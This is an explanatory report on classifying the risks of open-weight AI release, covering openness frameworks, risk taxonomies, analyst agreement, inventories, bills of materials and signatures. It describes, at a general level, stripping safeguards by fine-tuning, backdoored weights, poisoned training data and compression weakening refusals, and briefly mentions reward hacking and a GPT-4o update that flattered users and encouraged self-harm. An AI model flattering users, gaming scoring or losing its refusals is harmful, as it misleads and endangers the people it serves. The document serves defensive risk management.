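# Classifying the risks of open AI development and release

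## Open AI development and the risks it adds

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Companies, universities and volunteer groups publish such models on hosting platforms, mainly Hugging Face and GitHub, and other developers use them to build products, do research and create further models. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are among the best known. Releasing a model this way lets many people use a technology that few organisations can afford to create. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Open release also ends the original developer's control over the copies, which changes which harms are possible and who can prevent them.

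### What a model consists of

A language model starts as an architecture, a design in code for a large network of numerical operations. The network's numbers are called parameters. Most are weights, which set how strongly one node of the network affects another. Training code feeds the network examples from a dataset and adjusts the weights step by step so that the outputs fit the examples better. The first and most expensive stage, pre-training, uses a broad collection of text that can run to trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller dataset so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests or handles a special task. Inference code loads the finished weights and computes an output from a user's input. A release usually also contains smaller files, such as the settings and the tokenizer, which cuts text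 into tokens.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) sorts these parts into datasets, code and weights, and separates the model from the system around it. A chatbot is a system that adds to the model an interface, logs of how people use it and often a content filter. This distinction matters for safety. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the weights can switch off an external filter with no effort. The download does include any refusals that the developer trained into the weights, but further fine-tuning can remove them too.

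Weights are also harder to inspect and repair than ordinary software. A programmer can read source code and correct the faulty line, but weights are billions of numbers with no such line to correct, and even the developers have no blueprint of the logic that training produced. If a dataset turns out to contain fraudulent material, Basdevant and colleagues see no simple way to remove its influence from the model short of retraining it. A fault introduced at one stage can therefore go unnoticed until several stages later, or never be found.

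### Contributing to a model and receiving one

Open development means that outsiders help build a model, while open release means that they can obtain it afterwards. The BigScience community developed its language model BLOOM openly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that more than 1,000 researchers took part, in over 30 working groups on subjects from dataset creation to carbon footprint. OpenAI instead trained gpt-oss-120b itself and then published the weights, which Casper and colleagues found were being downloaded from Hugging Face over three million times a month.

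Open development lets more people put something faulty or harmful into a model, while open release lets more people misuse the finished model. Many projects do both, and the distinction becomes less clear after publication. People fine-tune a released model, combine it with others and publish the derivative, often in another country, so a model from a closed laboratory gains many outside contributors. Some initiatives explore whether outsiders could submit patches to the weights themselves, which maintainers (the people with the right to accept changes) would merge as they merge code.

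### Open source, open weights and the levels between

The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, defines open-source AI more narrowly than the many people who apply the term to any downloadable model. Its Open Source AI Definition requires that users be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must therefore supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

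*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* does not require developers to publish all their training data. In its answers on the definition, the Open Source Initiative says a stricter rule would exclude fields such as medicine, where the law forbids sharing records. Critics object that withholding any of the data weakens reproducibility, transparency and security. They have a point on security, since nobody can find a planted record by searching a description of a dataset. Even without a full-data requirement, few prominent models meet the definition. Volunteers who tested it found that Pythia, OLMo and T5, among others, met it, but Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe the definition requires.

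White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, split the question in two. Completeness concerns which parts the developer has published, and openness concerns whether the licences allow free use. They define 17 components and arrange them in three cumulative classes:

- Class III, Open Model, takes in the architecture, the final parameters and basic documentation, including evaluation results.
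- Class II, Open Tooling, adds the code for training, inference and evaluation, together with the evaluation data.
- Class I, Open Science, adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper and intermediate versions of the weights.

One required component under a restrictive licence is enough to keep a release out of a class.

Solaiman classifies releases by how much access outsiders have to the system, and largely leaves licences aside. She places each example according to how its developer first released the model.

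| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or selected outputs | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | The timing of each step | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Inputs and outputs through an interface | Who uses the model and how | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API (a programming interface) | Requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | Accounts, request limits, filters | GPT-3 |
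| Downloadable | The weights, without some other parts | Very little once copies exist | OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All parts | Very little once copies exist | GPT-J |

The schemes can classify the same model differently. Solaiman counts BLOOM as fully open. White and colleagues call it only "source-available" because its licence restricts some uses, and the Open Source Initiative's volunteers thought it would probably meet the Initiative's definition if its licence terms were changed. Anyone who wants to build a business on BLOOM needs to know which classification applies. For a risk analysis, the licence matters less than which files people have, because someone who intends harm can ignore the licence. The label "open source" is also not a safety rating, since the Open Source Initiative deliberately left safety limits out of its definition.

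A model's place on the gradient can also change without a decision by its developer. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion, an image generator, through hosted access and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. One company can also release models at different levels of the gradient. Meta recently released Muse Spark Open with open weights and kept its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, as TechCentral.ie reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

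Someone who can download a model may not have the hardware to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running even a reduced-precision version of Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight high-end Nvidia processors, at an upfront cost of about $200,000. By contrast, a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer. Two releases at the same level of openness can therefore differ greatly in how many people can use them for good or harm.

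### Five properties that bring both benefit and risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, identified five properties that set open models apart from closed ones. (A foundation model is a large model that others adapt to many tasks; they call it open if its weights are widely available.)

First, open release broadens access. After DeepSeek published R1, independent researchers could study the safety of a model close to the frontier. But developers have little means of limiting access to selected users. Meta tried to do this with its first LLaMA model in 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues cite the episode to show how hard such limits are to enforce.

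Users can also customize open models more than closed ones. The finance company Ramp and the accounting firm EY are fine-tuning Nvidia's open models for financial documents, according to PYMNTS in *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Casper and colleagues counted thousands of text models whose safeguards people had disabled with the same technique. Researchers have also undone the safeguards of closed models through fine-tuning services that some companies sell, but those companies set the terms and can withdraw the service.

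People can also run open models on their own devices. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, without a signal. Many well-known image generators run on an ordinary phone or laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to stop the spread of models that people use to make sexual images of others without their consent.

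A developer cannot withdraw access to an open model once people have downloaded it. This helps scientists, who can repeat a study on a downloaded model, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. It is a problem when the model has a flaw. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for the copies of its open model gpt-oss that people have downloaded. Hosting platforms can deter casual users by deleting a model, but they cannot remove copies from other people's machines, and the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

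The fifth property is weaker monitoring. The provider of a closed model can notice a suspicious account and block it, but by default the developer of an open model does not see how people use it. This privacy may appeal to a company with confidential documents, and also to a fraudster. Some oversight is still possible when people rent the model from a specialised hosting service, because the host knows which model it is running.

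Kapoor and colleagues derive wider benefits from these properties. More people get a say in what model behaviour is acceptable, competition grows among the firms that build applications, and journalists and auditors can examine a model directly. Each benefit has limits. Researchers who have only the weights cannot compare a model's biases with those in its training data. Developers of open models also lack the usage records that closed developers use to improve their products, and open weights do little to reduce concentration in the chip market. Kapoor and colleagues also expect customization to reduce the risk that many applications fail in the same way. That depends on how much downstream developers change, because they inherit any flaws they leave in place.

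The stakes on either side rise with capability. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. By September, Mozilla estimated the lag at about four months.

### Malicious code and three other ways to cause harm

The threat that most people think of first is malicious code hidden in ordinary open-source software. An attacker offers a public project a change that looks useful, or takes over a maintainer's account, and the hidden code then runs on the machine of everyone who installs the next version. The 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, broadly followed this pattern. AI projects face the same threat because they rely on open-source libraries to prepare data and to train and run models.

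Reviewers who check only a release's code will miss harmful data and weights. Someone can plant harmful records in a training dataset, or publish weights with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Casper and colleagues consider long supply chains, in which many parties modify a model and pass it on, especially prone to such tampering because any one of those parties can do it.

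Some risks come from honest mistakes and involve no attacker. The GPT-4o update was one such mistake. A filter meant to remove dangerous material from the training data may also fail without anyone noticing until a long training run is over. Developers make licensing mistakes too. White and colleagues report that developers republish fine-tuned models under permissive licences although the original licence forbids it, which creates legal trouble for them and for those who rely on the new licence.

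A release can also lead to harm even if every part of it is sound. People have fine-tuned open image models to produce sexual images of specific real people, and Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Checking the original files for tampering would not have revealed this harm, because it came from how others modified and used their copies.

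### Hazard, failure pathway, severity and likelihood

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "hazard" to mean any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, while *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses it for conditions that can result in harm. The second sense suits open releases better, because a flawed weights file can sit on a server for months before it causes harm. Security specialists use the word "threat" when someone intends the harm.

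A failure pathway is the sequence of events that leads from a cause in development or release to a harm. In one possible pathway for the image models, a developer publishes capable weights, someone fine-tunes them on photographs of a real person, a website distributes the derivative, and a user makes and circulates an image. Writing out the steps shows where someone could interrupt them, here at the website as well as at the original release. It also guards against the common shortcut of treating a model's capabilities as the risk itself. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) stresses that capabilities are sources of risk, so a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge is only a starting point for estimating the risk.

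Severity is how bad the harm would be, and likelihood is the probability that it occurs. Touzet and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, following ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards. Marginal risk is narrower, covering only the risk that a release adds to what already exists without it.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) shows, for the European law, that a likelihood means little unless the event is specified. Suppose that one conversation in a million with a model leads to harm, independently of the others. The probability of harm is 0.000001 for a single conversation, but the probability of at least one harm in three million conversations is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000, or about 95%. The provider of a closed model can count the conversations, but the developer of an open-weight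 model can count only some of the downloads and has to guess the rest, so the same uncertainty about a single conversation leads to much greater uncertainty about harm over a year. An empty incident record does not show that the probability of harm is zero, and if monitoring is weak, harm may already have occurred unnoticed.

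## Choosing how to classify the risks

A risk analysis needs a list of the ways an open release could lead to harm. A classification, or taxonomy, gives the analyst headings for that list, and the choice of headings affects which risks the analyst finds. A team that lists risks by type of attack will probably think of many attacks but may overlook accidents, such as a volunteer damaging a model by mistake.

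Published schemes differ mainly in which part of the path from cause to harm they classify. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) separates risk sources, its term for hazards, from harms. An analyst who mixes the two in one list can count the same problem twice, for example as poisoned training data and as the wrong medical advice that results from it.

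### An invented case

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight chat model that refuses 95 out of 100 harmful test requests. A volunteer compresses the model to fit on a laptop by storing each weight with fewer digits. The volunteer checks that the copy still answers ordinary questions well, but publishes it without testing whether it still refuses harmful requests. The copy refuses only 70 of the same 100 requests. A fraudster downloads it and uses it to write deceptive emails that the original would have refused to write.

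This example uses fictional people and numbers to illustrate a real weakness. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compressing, merging or fine-tuning a model can weaken its protections without affecting its performance on tasks. The volunteer's check would therefore have missed the problem. The case is a useful test for a classification because it combines one person's honest mistake with deliberate misuse by another.

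### Classifying by cause

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorts dangerous AI systems into eight classes, by when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and which of four causes made them so. The causes are people acting on purpose, people making a mistake, the environment (for example, radiation that flips a bit in the hardware) and the system itself (for example, by modifying itself).

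The fraudster belongs under "on purpose, after deployment". The volunteer made a mistake that could count as either before or after deployment, because the volunteer compressed the model after the company deployed it but before publishing the compressed copy. Yampolskiy's scheme works best for a product with a single deployment date. An open model gets a new deployment date whenever someone publishes a derivative, so an analyst has to specify whose release "before" and "after" refer to.

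The AI Risk Repository, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has a similar causal taxonomy. It contains over 1,700 risks from the literature, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). Its editors record whether a human or an AI system caused each risk, whether the cause was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Each question has an "other" answer for risks that fit neither option or that the original source leaves unclear. A separate domain taxonomy sorts the same risks by subject, such as misinformation or privacy.

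The MIT scheme records the actor and the intention separately, which Yampolskiy's list of causes does not. But two analysts could still reasonably disagree about the compressed copy. One might name the volunteer as the cause, and the other might name the model, since it produced the deceptive emails. They can avoid the dispute by classifying each step of the failure pathway separately. The compression is then classified as human and unintentional, and the fraud as human and intentional.

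Causal classes are also very broad. Malicious code, planted training records and backdoored weights all fall under "human, intentional, before deployment", yet each needs a different check by a different specialist. A causal scheme helps an analyst notice that a list includes attacks but no mistakes, but it doesn't help them decide which files to inspect.

### Classifying by stage

Casper and colleagues follow the life of a model from training to use, although they classify safeguards and not failures. They distinguish five stages:

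- Training data curation keeps harmful material out of the data so that the model does not learn dangerous skills from it.
- Tamper-resistant training and unlearning make it harder for others to remove safeguards or restore dangerous knowledge.
- Tampering evaluations measure how the model behaves after someone has modified it.
- Staged deployment starts with partial access, while the developer can still change the plans for release.
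- Provenance and forensics help researchers trace copies and derivatives once the model is in use.

In the invented case, the company could have compressed its own model before release and repeated the 100 test requests, which would count as a tampering evaluation. After release, forensic methods might show that the volunteer's copy derives from the company's model. None of the five stages includes guidance for the volunteer, who could have found the fault most easily by running the same test.

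A list of stages makes omissions easy to see. Casper and colleagues compared four earlier overviews with their own and found that one covered only training data and training methods, omitting tampering evaluations, staged deployment and provenance. However, the five stages are not a complete safety plan. Casper and colleagues include a technical safeguard only if it has distinct implications for open weights and users cannot trivially disable it. They deliberately leave out content filters, the provenance of training data, acceptable-use policies, incident reporting and the replacement of faulty models. The stages also omit code review, so a project that used them as its only checklist could overlook a malicious contribution.

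### Classifying by intent after release

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese model developer Z.AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It covers models close to the frontier and divides the risks that open release creates or increases into misuse and accidents.

Two of the four misuse risks in this classification, weak monitoring and removable safeguards, are familiar properties of open models. The other two are malicious actors adding to their existing abilities and the lack of enforceable labels on AI-generated content. The two accident risks are that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when the data is harmless and nobody intends it, and that flaws in a widely used base model can spread to the many applications that depend on it.

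The volunteer's mistake fits best under the unintended weakening of safeguards, although Tse and colleagues describe that risk for fine-tuning, so the analyst has to extend it to compression. The fraudster's actions belong under misuse. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning such models takes substantial computing power and expertise. The case weakens this argument because compression reduces the hardware a user needs, so a volunteer can unintentionally make misuse easier for actors with fewer resources.

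Classifying risks by intent requires information that the analyst may not have. One volunteer might weaken a model's refusals by accident and another might do so on purpose. If they published files that gave the same test results, the first case would still count as an accident and the second as tampering. An analyst who does not know the motive should record it as unknown rather than guess it from the damage.

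Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, and systemic risks, which threaten society more widely. They exclude both because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes either worse than proprietary release does, and they plan to add them if such evidence appears. This is a defensible way to keep the framework focused on what openness changes. But they also say that decentralised release makes a model's spread and effects harder to track, so evidence of systemic harm could take a long time to appear.

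The boundary between accidents and systemic risks is also less firm than the omission suggests. Gipiškis and colleagues follow the EU AI Act in describing systemic risk partly by how quickly harm can spread along the value chain. Tse and colleagues' list of accidents includes something close to this: flaws that spread from a base model and cause cascading failures. Their thresholds for unacceptable outcomes also include loss of control. The absence of loss of control from the two lists is therefore not a finding that an open model cannot get out of control.

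### Classifying by harm or by attack

Companies that run a downloaded model often start from the harm they want to avoid. Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote a taxonomy for them in October 2026, in a whitepaper that Microsoft lists as *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. It sorts 30 types of risk into five broader categories: bias, harmful content, cybersecurity, the protection of data, and the way people and AI systems interact. The companies argue that open and closed models share many risks, but that the user of an open model may have to supply controls that the provider of a closed model would run. They keep the taxonomy on GitHub, where anyone can propose revisions, so an analyst should note which version a project used.

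The deceptive emails could go under cybersecurity, as part of an attack, or under content, as harmful text. Neither category records how the model lost its refusals, so the classification leaves out the volunteer's role. The whitepaper deals with origins separately. According to Help Net Security, it advises checking a file's cryptographic signature before testing the model's behaviour, and recording an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk. A signature could show a company that it had downloaded the volunteer's copy instead of the original, but not whether the refusals still worked.

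Classification by harm suits testing because testers need a specific kind of output to look for. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that combines shared risk definitions with tests and further training to correct weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine reports that NVIDIA developed it with Microsoft and partners in the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has also built the taxonomy (in full, the Enterprise Model Risk Management Taxonomy) into its Safety Index. The index uses legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, since otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

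Some tests cover more than these five categories, and others cover them only in part. The AI security company Gray Swan (2026) announced 12 benchmarks made with NVIDIA under nearly the same five headings. It lists separate benchmarks for chemical and biological risks and for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a weakness in a task's scoring instead of completing the task. Anyone reading a score for one of the five categories should check which of the 30 types the test covered. The score also applies only to the file the testers ran, so a good result for the company's model would be weak evidence about the volunteer's compressed copy.

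Security specialists classify attacks. MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which arranges attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal at each step (a tactic) and the method used to reach it (a technique). ATLAS extends MITRE's older ATT&CK framework for conventional computer systems. Zhang points out that such frameworks start from observed behaviour, so a new kind of attack may have no entry yet. The volunteer has no clear place in ATLAS because nobody attacked the model; the fraudster only used it.

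The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a top-ten list of security weaknesses in applications built on language models. Its entry on the supply chain could cover a business that builds a product on the volunteer's copy. Other entries no longer apply after an open release. For example, RAND, a US research institute, matches isolated storage of weights with OWASP's entry on model theft in a table of security measures, but theft is unnecessary once the weights are public. OWASP also renumbers its entries between editions (the supply chain moved from fifth to third in the 2025 edition), so analysts should record the edition along with the number.

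### Which schemes cover both sides of a release

An analyst of an open project needs to track both what goes into the model and what happens to the published copies. Several of the classification schemes cover only part of this.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Where the compressed copy belongs | What enters the project | What follows the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Cause and timing | A mistake, followed by deliberate misuse | Yes, in broad classes | Yes, in broad classes |
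| MIT causal taxonomy | Actor, intention and timing | Depends on which step the analyst classifies | Yes, in broad classes | Yes, in broad classes |
| Casper and colleagues | Safeguards by stage | Tampering evaluations; provenance | Training data only | Tampering, staged access and tracing |
| Tse and colleagues | Misuse and accidents | Unintended weakening, followed by misuse | No | Yes |
| Microsoft and NVIDIA | Kinds of harm | Cybersecurity or content | In the advice on provenance, not in the categories | Yes |
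| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' goals and methods | No clear place | Attacks only | Attacks only |
| OWASP list | Security weaknesses | Supply chain | Supply chain and poisoned data | Weaknesses in applications |

Only the two causal schemes have classes for both attacks and mistakes before and after release, but those classes are too broad to guide an inspection. Larger catalogues give more detail. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) presents IBM's catalogue, which has entries on both training data and model outputs, and a toolkit that lets developers link each risk to benchmarks, datasets and research papers. Gipiškis and colleagues cover model development, evaluation, attacks, deployment and effects on society. Unlike the shorter lists, theirs includes the risk that people without knowledge of a field will relabel or merge its data and make the data harmful to train on.

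Gipiškis and colleagues offer their catalogue as a checklist that lowers the chance of missing a risk, though they do not claim it is exhaustive. They admit that its categories overlap, and they do not want readers to treat the headings as a taxonomy. A project can use the catalogue to find risks and a smaller scheme to organise them.

### Testing for gaps and overlaps

Before adopting a scheme, a team can try it on failure pathways that it did not take from the scheme itself. Incident reports, a large catalogue and conversations with the people who handle code, data and releases are all good sources. Consider these six pathways:

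1. A contributor hides malicious code in the training software.
2. Someone plants false records in a dataset.
3. A maintainer publishes the wrong weights file by mistake.
4. A volunteer's compressed copy loses some of its refusals.
5. Someone fine-tunes a sound image model on photographs of a real person to make sexual images.
6. A flaw in a base model spreads to hundreds of applications.

The misuse and accident lists of Tse and colleagues cover only the last three of the six, because they leave out development and the preparation of a release. Yampolskiy's taxonomy can classify all six, but it puts the malicious code and the false records in the same class. A scheme can thus pass a test for gaps because its classes are too broad to be informative. An "other" class also hides gaps, so the team should read everything that analysts put there and look for a missing heading.

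The team finds overlaps by counting the pathways that fit more than one class. Overlap does little harm in a catalogue that people search, but it matters if someone adds up the risks in each class, because a pathway in two classes is then counted twice. A written rule can often resolve an overlap, such as a rule that analysts classify each step by the person who took it.

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann set out a more formal test in 2013, and Zhang applies it to a taxonomy of threat actors. The test has eight objective conditions. For example, the designer must have examined all the things to be classified or a representative sample, every class must contain at least one example, no class may repeat another, and the last round of revision must have changed nothing. Five further conditions are matters of judgement and require the taxonomy to be concise, robust, comprehensive, easy to extend,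 and able to explain something about what it classifies.

A scheme with few headings can still produce more combinations than a team could examine. Zhang's profiles have six attributes, such as money and available time. Zhang considers this concise because six is within seven plus or minus two, the range that the psychologist George Miller gave as a limit on manageable complexity. But five of the attributes have five levels and one has four, so the 29 levels allow 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 12,500 different profiles.

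Zhang concludes that the taxonomy meets all 13 conditions. This evidence is weaker because Zhang both designed and judged the taxonomy. The test did not have independent analysts classify the same threat actors and compare their answers.

### Measuring agreement between analysts

A classification is hard to rely on if the result depends on who does the classifying. To measure this dependence, two analysts classify the same pathways independently. If they label 50 pathways as intentional or unintentional and agree on 40, their observed agreement is 40/50, or 0.8.

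This figure is flattering, because they would sometimes agree even if they guessed. If each analyst puts half of the pathways in each class, the probability that both choose "intentional" by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability for "unintentional" is the same, so chance agreement is 0.5. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

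By guessing, the analysts would have agreed about 25 times. They agreed 15 times more than that, out of a possible 25. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Landis and Koch, in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), call kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, though they admit that the boundaries are arbitrary. With only 50 pathways, an approximate 95% confidence interval around a kappa of 0.6 runs from 0.38 to 0.82, so a difference of 0.05 is too small to justify choosing one scheme over another.

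Kappa also depends on how common each class is. Suppose that both analysts call 45 of the 50 pathways unintentional and again agree on 40. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. Kappa is low because, with these totals, all 40 agreements concern unintentional pathways. A team that cares most about rare attacks would want to know that the analysts never agree on an intentional pathway, which the raw figure of 80% does not show.

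The disagreements are often more useful than the agreement score. If most of them concern derivatives, the definitions probably don't specify whose deployment counts. The team can add a rule and repeat the exercise on new pathways, since analysts may remember their answers to the old ones. For a scheme with several questions, such as MIT's causal taxonomy, it helps to calculate kappa separately for each question, because analysts may agree well on timing but poorly on who caused the harm. High agreement does not prove that a classification is right, because two analysts with the same training can make the same mistake.

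### Matching the scheme to the user

Even a consistent scheme may not help with a particular decision. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) argues that taxonomies define risks well but give little guidance on finding the ones that matter for a particular use. Anyone choosing a scheme should therefore start from the decision they have to make.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open catalogue of failures in AI systems, offers views of its taxonomy for different users. In AVID's *Taxonomy Library*, the effect view is for auditors assessing the risks of a finished system or one of its components, and the lifecycle view is for developers building one. According to AVID, the same person may need both at different times.

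The choice of scheme for an open release depends on who will use it. A scheme based on stages suits maintainers best, because they can assign each stage to someone and check it before the work moves on. A developer deciding whether to publish weights can start with the lists of Tse and colleagues, which focus on what changes after release. A business that wants to use a downloaded model will find the Microsoft and NVIDIA categories closer to its concerns and can connect them to existing tests. Security teams already work with ATLAS and OWASP, but they need another scheme for mistakes and for the misuse of a model that nobody has attacked. A causal taxonomy is more practical for researchers who compare incidents across many projects, because its few questions apply to almost any case.

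### Combining two schemes in a grid

An open project that accepts contributions and publishes weights can classify its risks by both stage and intent. Its analysts can make a table with stages as rows and intentions as columns, then look for failure pathways in every cell.

| Where the step occurs | On purpose | By mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A contributor plants false records in the training data | A filter lets dangerous material into the training data |
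| Preparation of the release | Someone takes over a maintainer's account and replaces the weights | A maintainer publishes the wrong weights file |
| After the release | A fraudster uses a derivative to write deceptive emails | A volunteer's compression weakens the refusals |

Where a step belongs in the grid depends on which release the grid describes, so each analyst should name that release at the top. The compression happened after the company released the original model, but it was part of preparing the volunteer's release. In a grid for the volunteer's release, the test that the volunteer skipped therefore belongs in the middle row.

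Analysts enter each step of a pathway in its own cell and link the steps. The compressed copy then appears as a mistake that leads to deliberate misuse, and the company can see two places to intervene. It could publish its own tested compressed version, so fewer people need the volunteer's, or it could supply a refusal test that volunteers can run on their copies. Analysts can also note in each entry who can act, using the roles in the AI value chain that Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, has examined with GitHub.

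The kind of harm works better as a label on each entry than as a third dimension. Splitting the six cells by the five Microsoft and NVIDIA categories would give 30 cells, and 50 pathways would average fewer than two per cell. With labels, the team can keep the table to one page and still find every pathway that ends in a data leak, for example. If a cell stays empty, the team should record whether it searched and found nothing or has not yet searched.

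## Listing the components and tracing where they came from

A team can search for failures only in components that it knows about, so it needs an inventory. The inventory should cover the data, code, weights, tokenizer and documentation, as well as the software frameworks that *Sentry* (2025) counts as part of a machine-learning supply chain. A language model usually also comes with a chat template, a short file that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. The inventory should also include things that users never download, such as the training machine and the account that publishes the files, because whoever controls these can change what users receive.

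For each component, the team records its source, who can change it, how someone checks a change, and who relies on it. The team needs to record the source as an exact file, because a publisher can replace the file behind a name such as "version 2". A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, identifies the file because, in practice, any change to the file produces a different hash.

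The team then marks each handover, a point where control passes from one party to another. They can find handovers by asking, at each step, who could replace the component without anyone else's consent. If the answer changes between two steps, a handover happened between them. Control can pass without any file moving, for example when a software library's author gives the project to someone else.

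### An inventory for an invented coding model

Suppose two maintainers build Heron, an open-weight model that repairs errors in Python programs. They download a company's base model from a hub (a hosting platform for models), fine-tune it on examples of repaired code and publish the result on the same hub. A volunteer then compresses Heron so it can run on laptops. In the table, each path starts with the component's source, and each arrow marks a handover.

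| Component | Path | Who can change it | Check on changes | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Company → hub → maintainers | Company, hub staff | Maintainers verify the company's signature | All users of Heron |
| Tokenizer | Company → hub → maintainers | Company, hub staff, maintainers | Maintainers compare its hash with the company's | Training run, all users |
| Repaired-code examples | 40 contributors → maintainers | Contributors, maintainers | A maintainer reads one example in 50 | Training run |
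| Training code | Contributors → maintainers | Either maintainer | The other maintainer reviews it | Training run |
| Software libraries | Library authors → package registry → maintainers | Library authors, registry staff | Maintainers fix the version but do not read the code | Training run, all users |
| Training machine | Cloud company → maintainers | Cloud staff, maintainers | None | Training run |
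| Fine-tuned weights | Maintainers → hub → users | Maintainers, hub staff | Maintainers run a coding test | Users, makers of derivatives |
| Chat template | Company → hub → maintainers → hub → users | Company, hub staff, maintainers | None | Chat applications |
| Documentation | Maintainers → hub → users | Maintainers, hub staff | None | Businesses choosing a model |
| Publishing account | Hub → maintainers | Hub staff, maintainers | The hub requires a second login code | Everyone who downloads Heron |
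| Compressed weights | Maintainers → hub → volunteer → hub → laptop users | Volunteer, hub staff | None | Laptop users |

The chat template and the compressed weights are each passed on four times without being checked. The template is easy to overlook because it is much smaller than the weights, but it affects every conversation in applications that use it. The fine-tuned weights are checked with a coding test, which can reveal a badly damaged model but cannot show that the file came from the training run the maintainers describe.

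### What an AI bill of materials contains

An AI bill of materials puts part of this inventory into a file that software can read. It covers models, datasets, licences, documentation and links to outside sources. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began as ways to list the parts of ordinary software.

SPDX 3.0 added fields for AI models and datasets that cover how the developer trained the model, its known limitations, its energy use and any assessment of its safety risks. SPDX can also express relationships, such as which dataset a developer used to train or test a model. CycloneDX, which OWASP maintains and the standards body Ecma International publishes as ECMA-424, includes a structured model card in the bill to describe the model's intended use, performance and limits. CycloneDX also has a pedigree section, where Heron's maintainers could name the base model as an ancestor.

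If the company later found a flaw in its base model, a business with such bills could search them for every product built on that model. The bills would help less with the table's middle columns. They can list a supplier or author, but the team still has to record who can approve a change and whether anyone checks it.

A bill of materials can also be valid but contain little useful information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,500 bills generated for models on Hugging Face. All the required fields were present, but meaningful descriptions and information on limitations, responsible use and environmental effects were often thin or missing. A buyer who asks only whether a model has a bill of materials will therefore learn little about its risks.

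### What a signature proves

Anyone who can replace a model file may also be able to edit the bill that describes it. A cryptographic signature makes such changes detectable. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends one signature for the whole collection of model files:

1. The producer computes a hash of each file and lists the hashes in a manifest.
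2. The producer signs the manifest with a secret key, which ties the list to the producer's identity.
3. The recipient decides whether to trust that identity and checks the signature.
4. The recipient computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

If everything matches, the recipient has the files that the producer signed, but the model may still be inaccurate, unfair or unsafe. A producer can also sign claims about the training process or a test score, but the signature proves only who made the claim. CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is for recipients to trust that producer less, which helps only after someone discovers that the claim is false.

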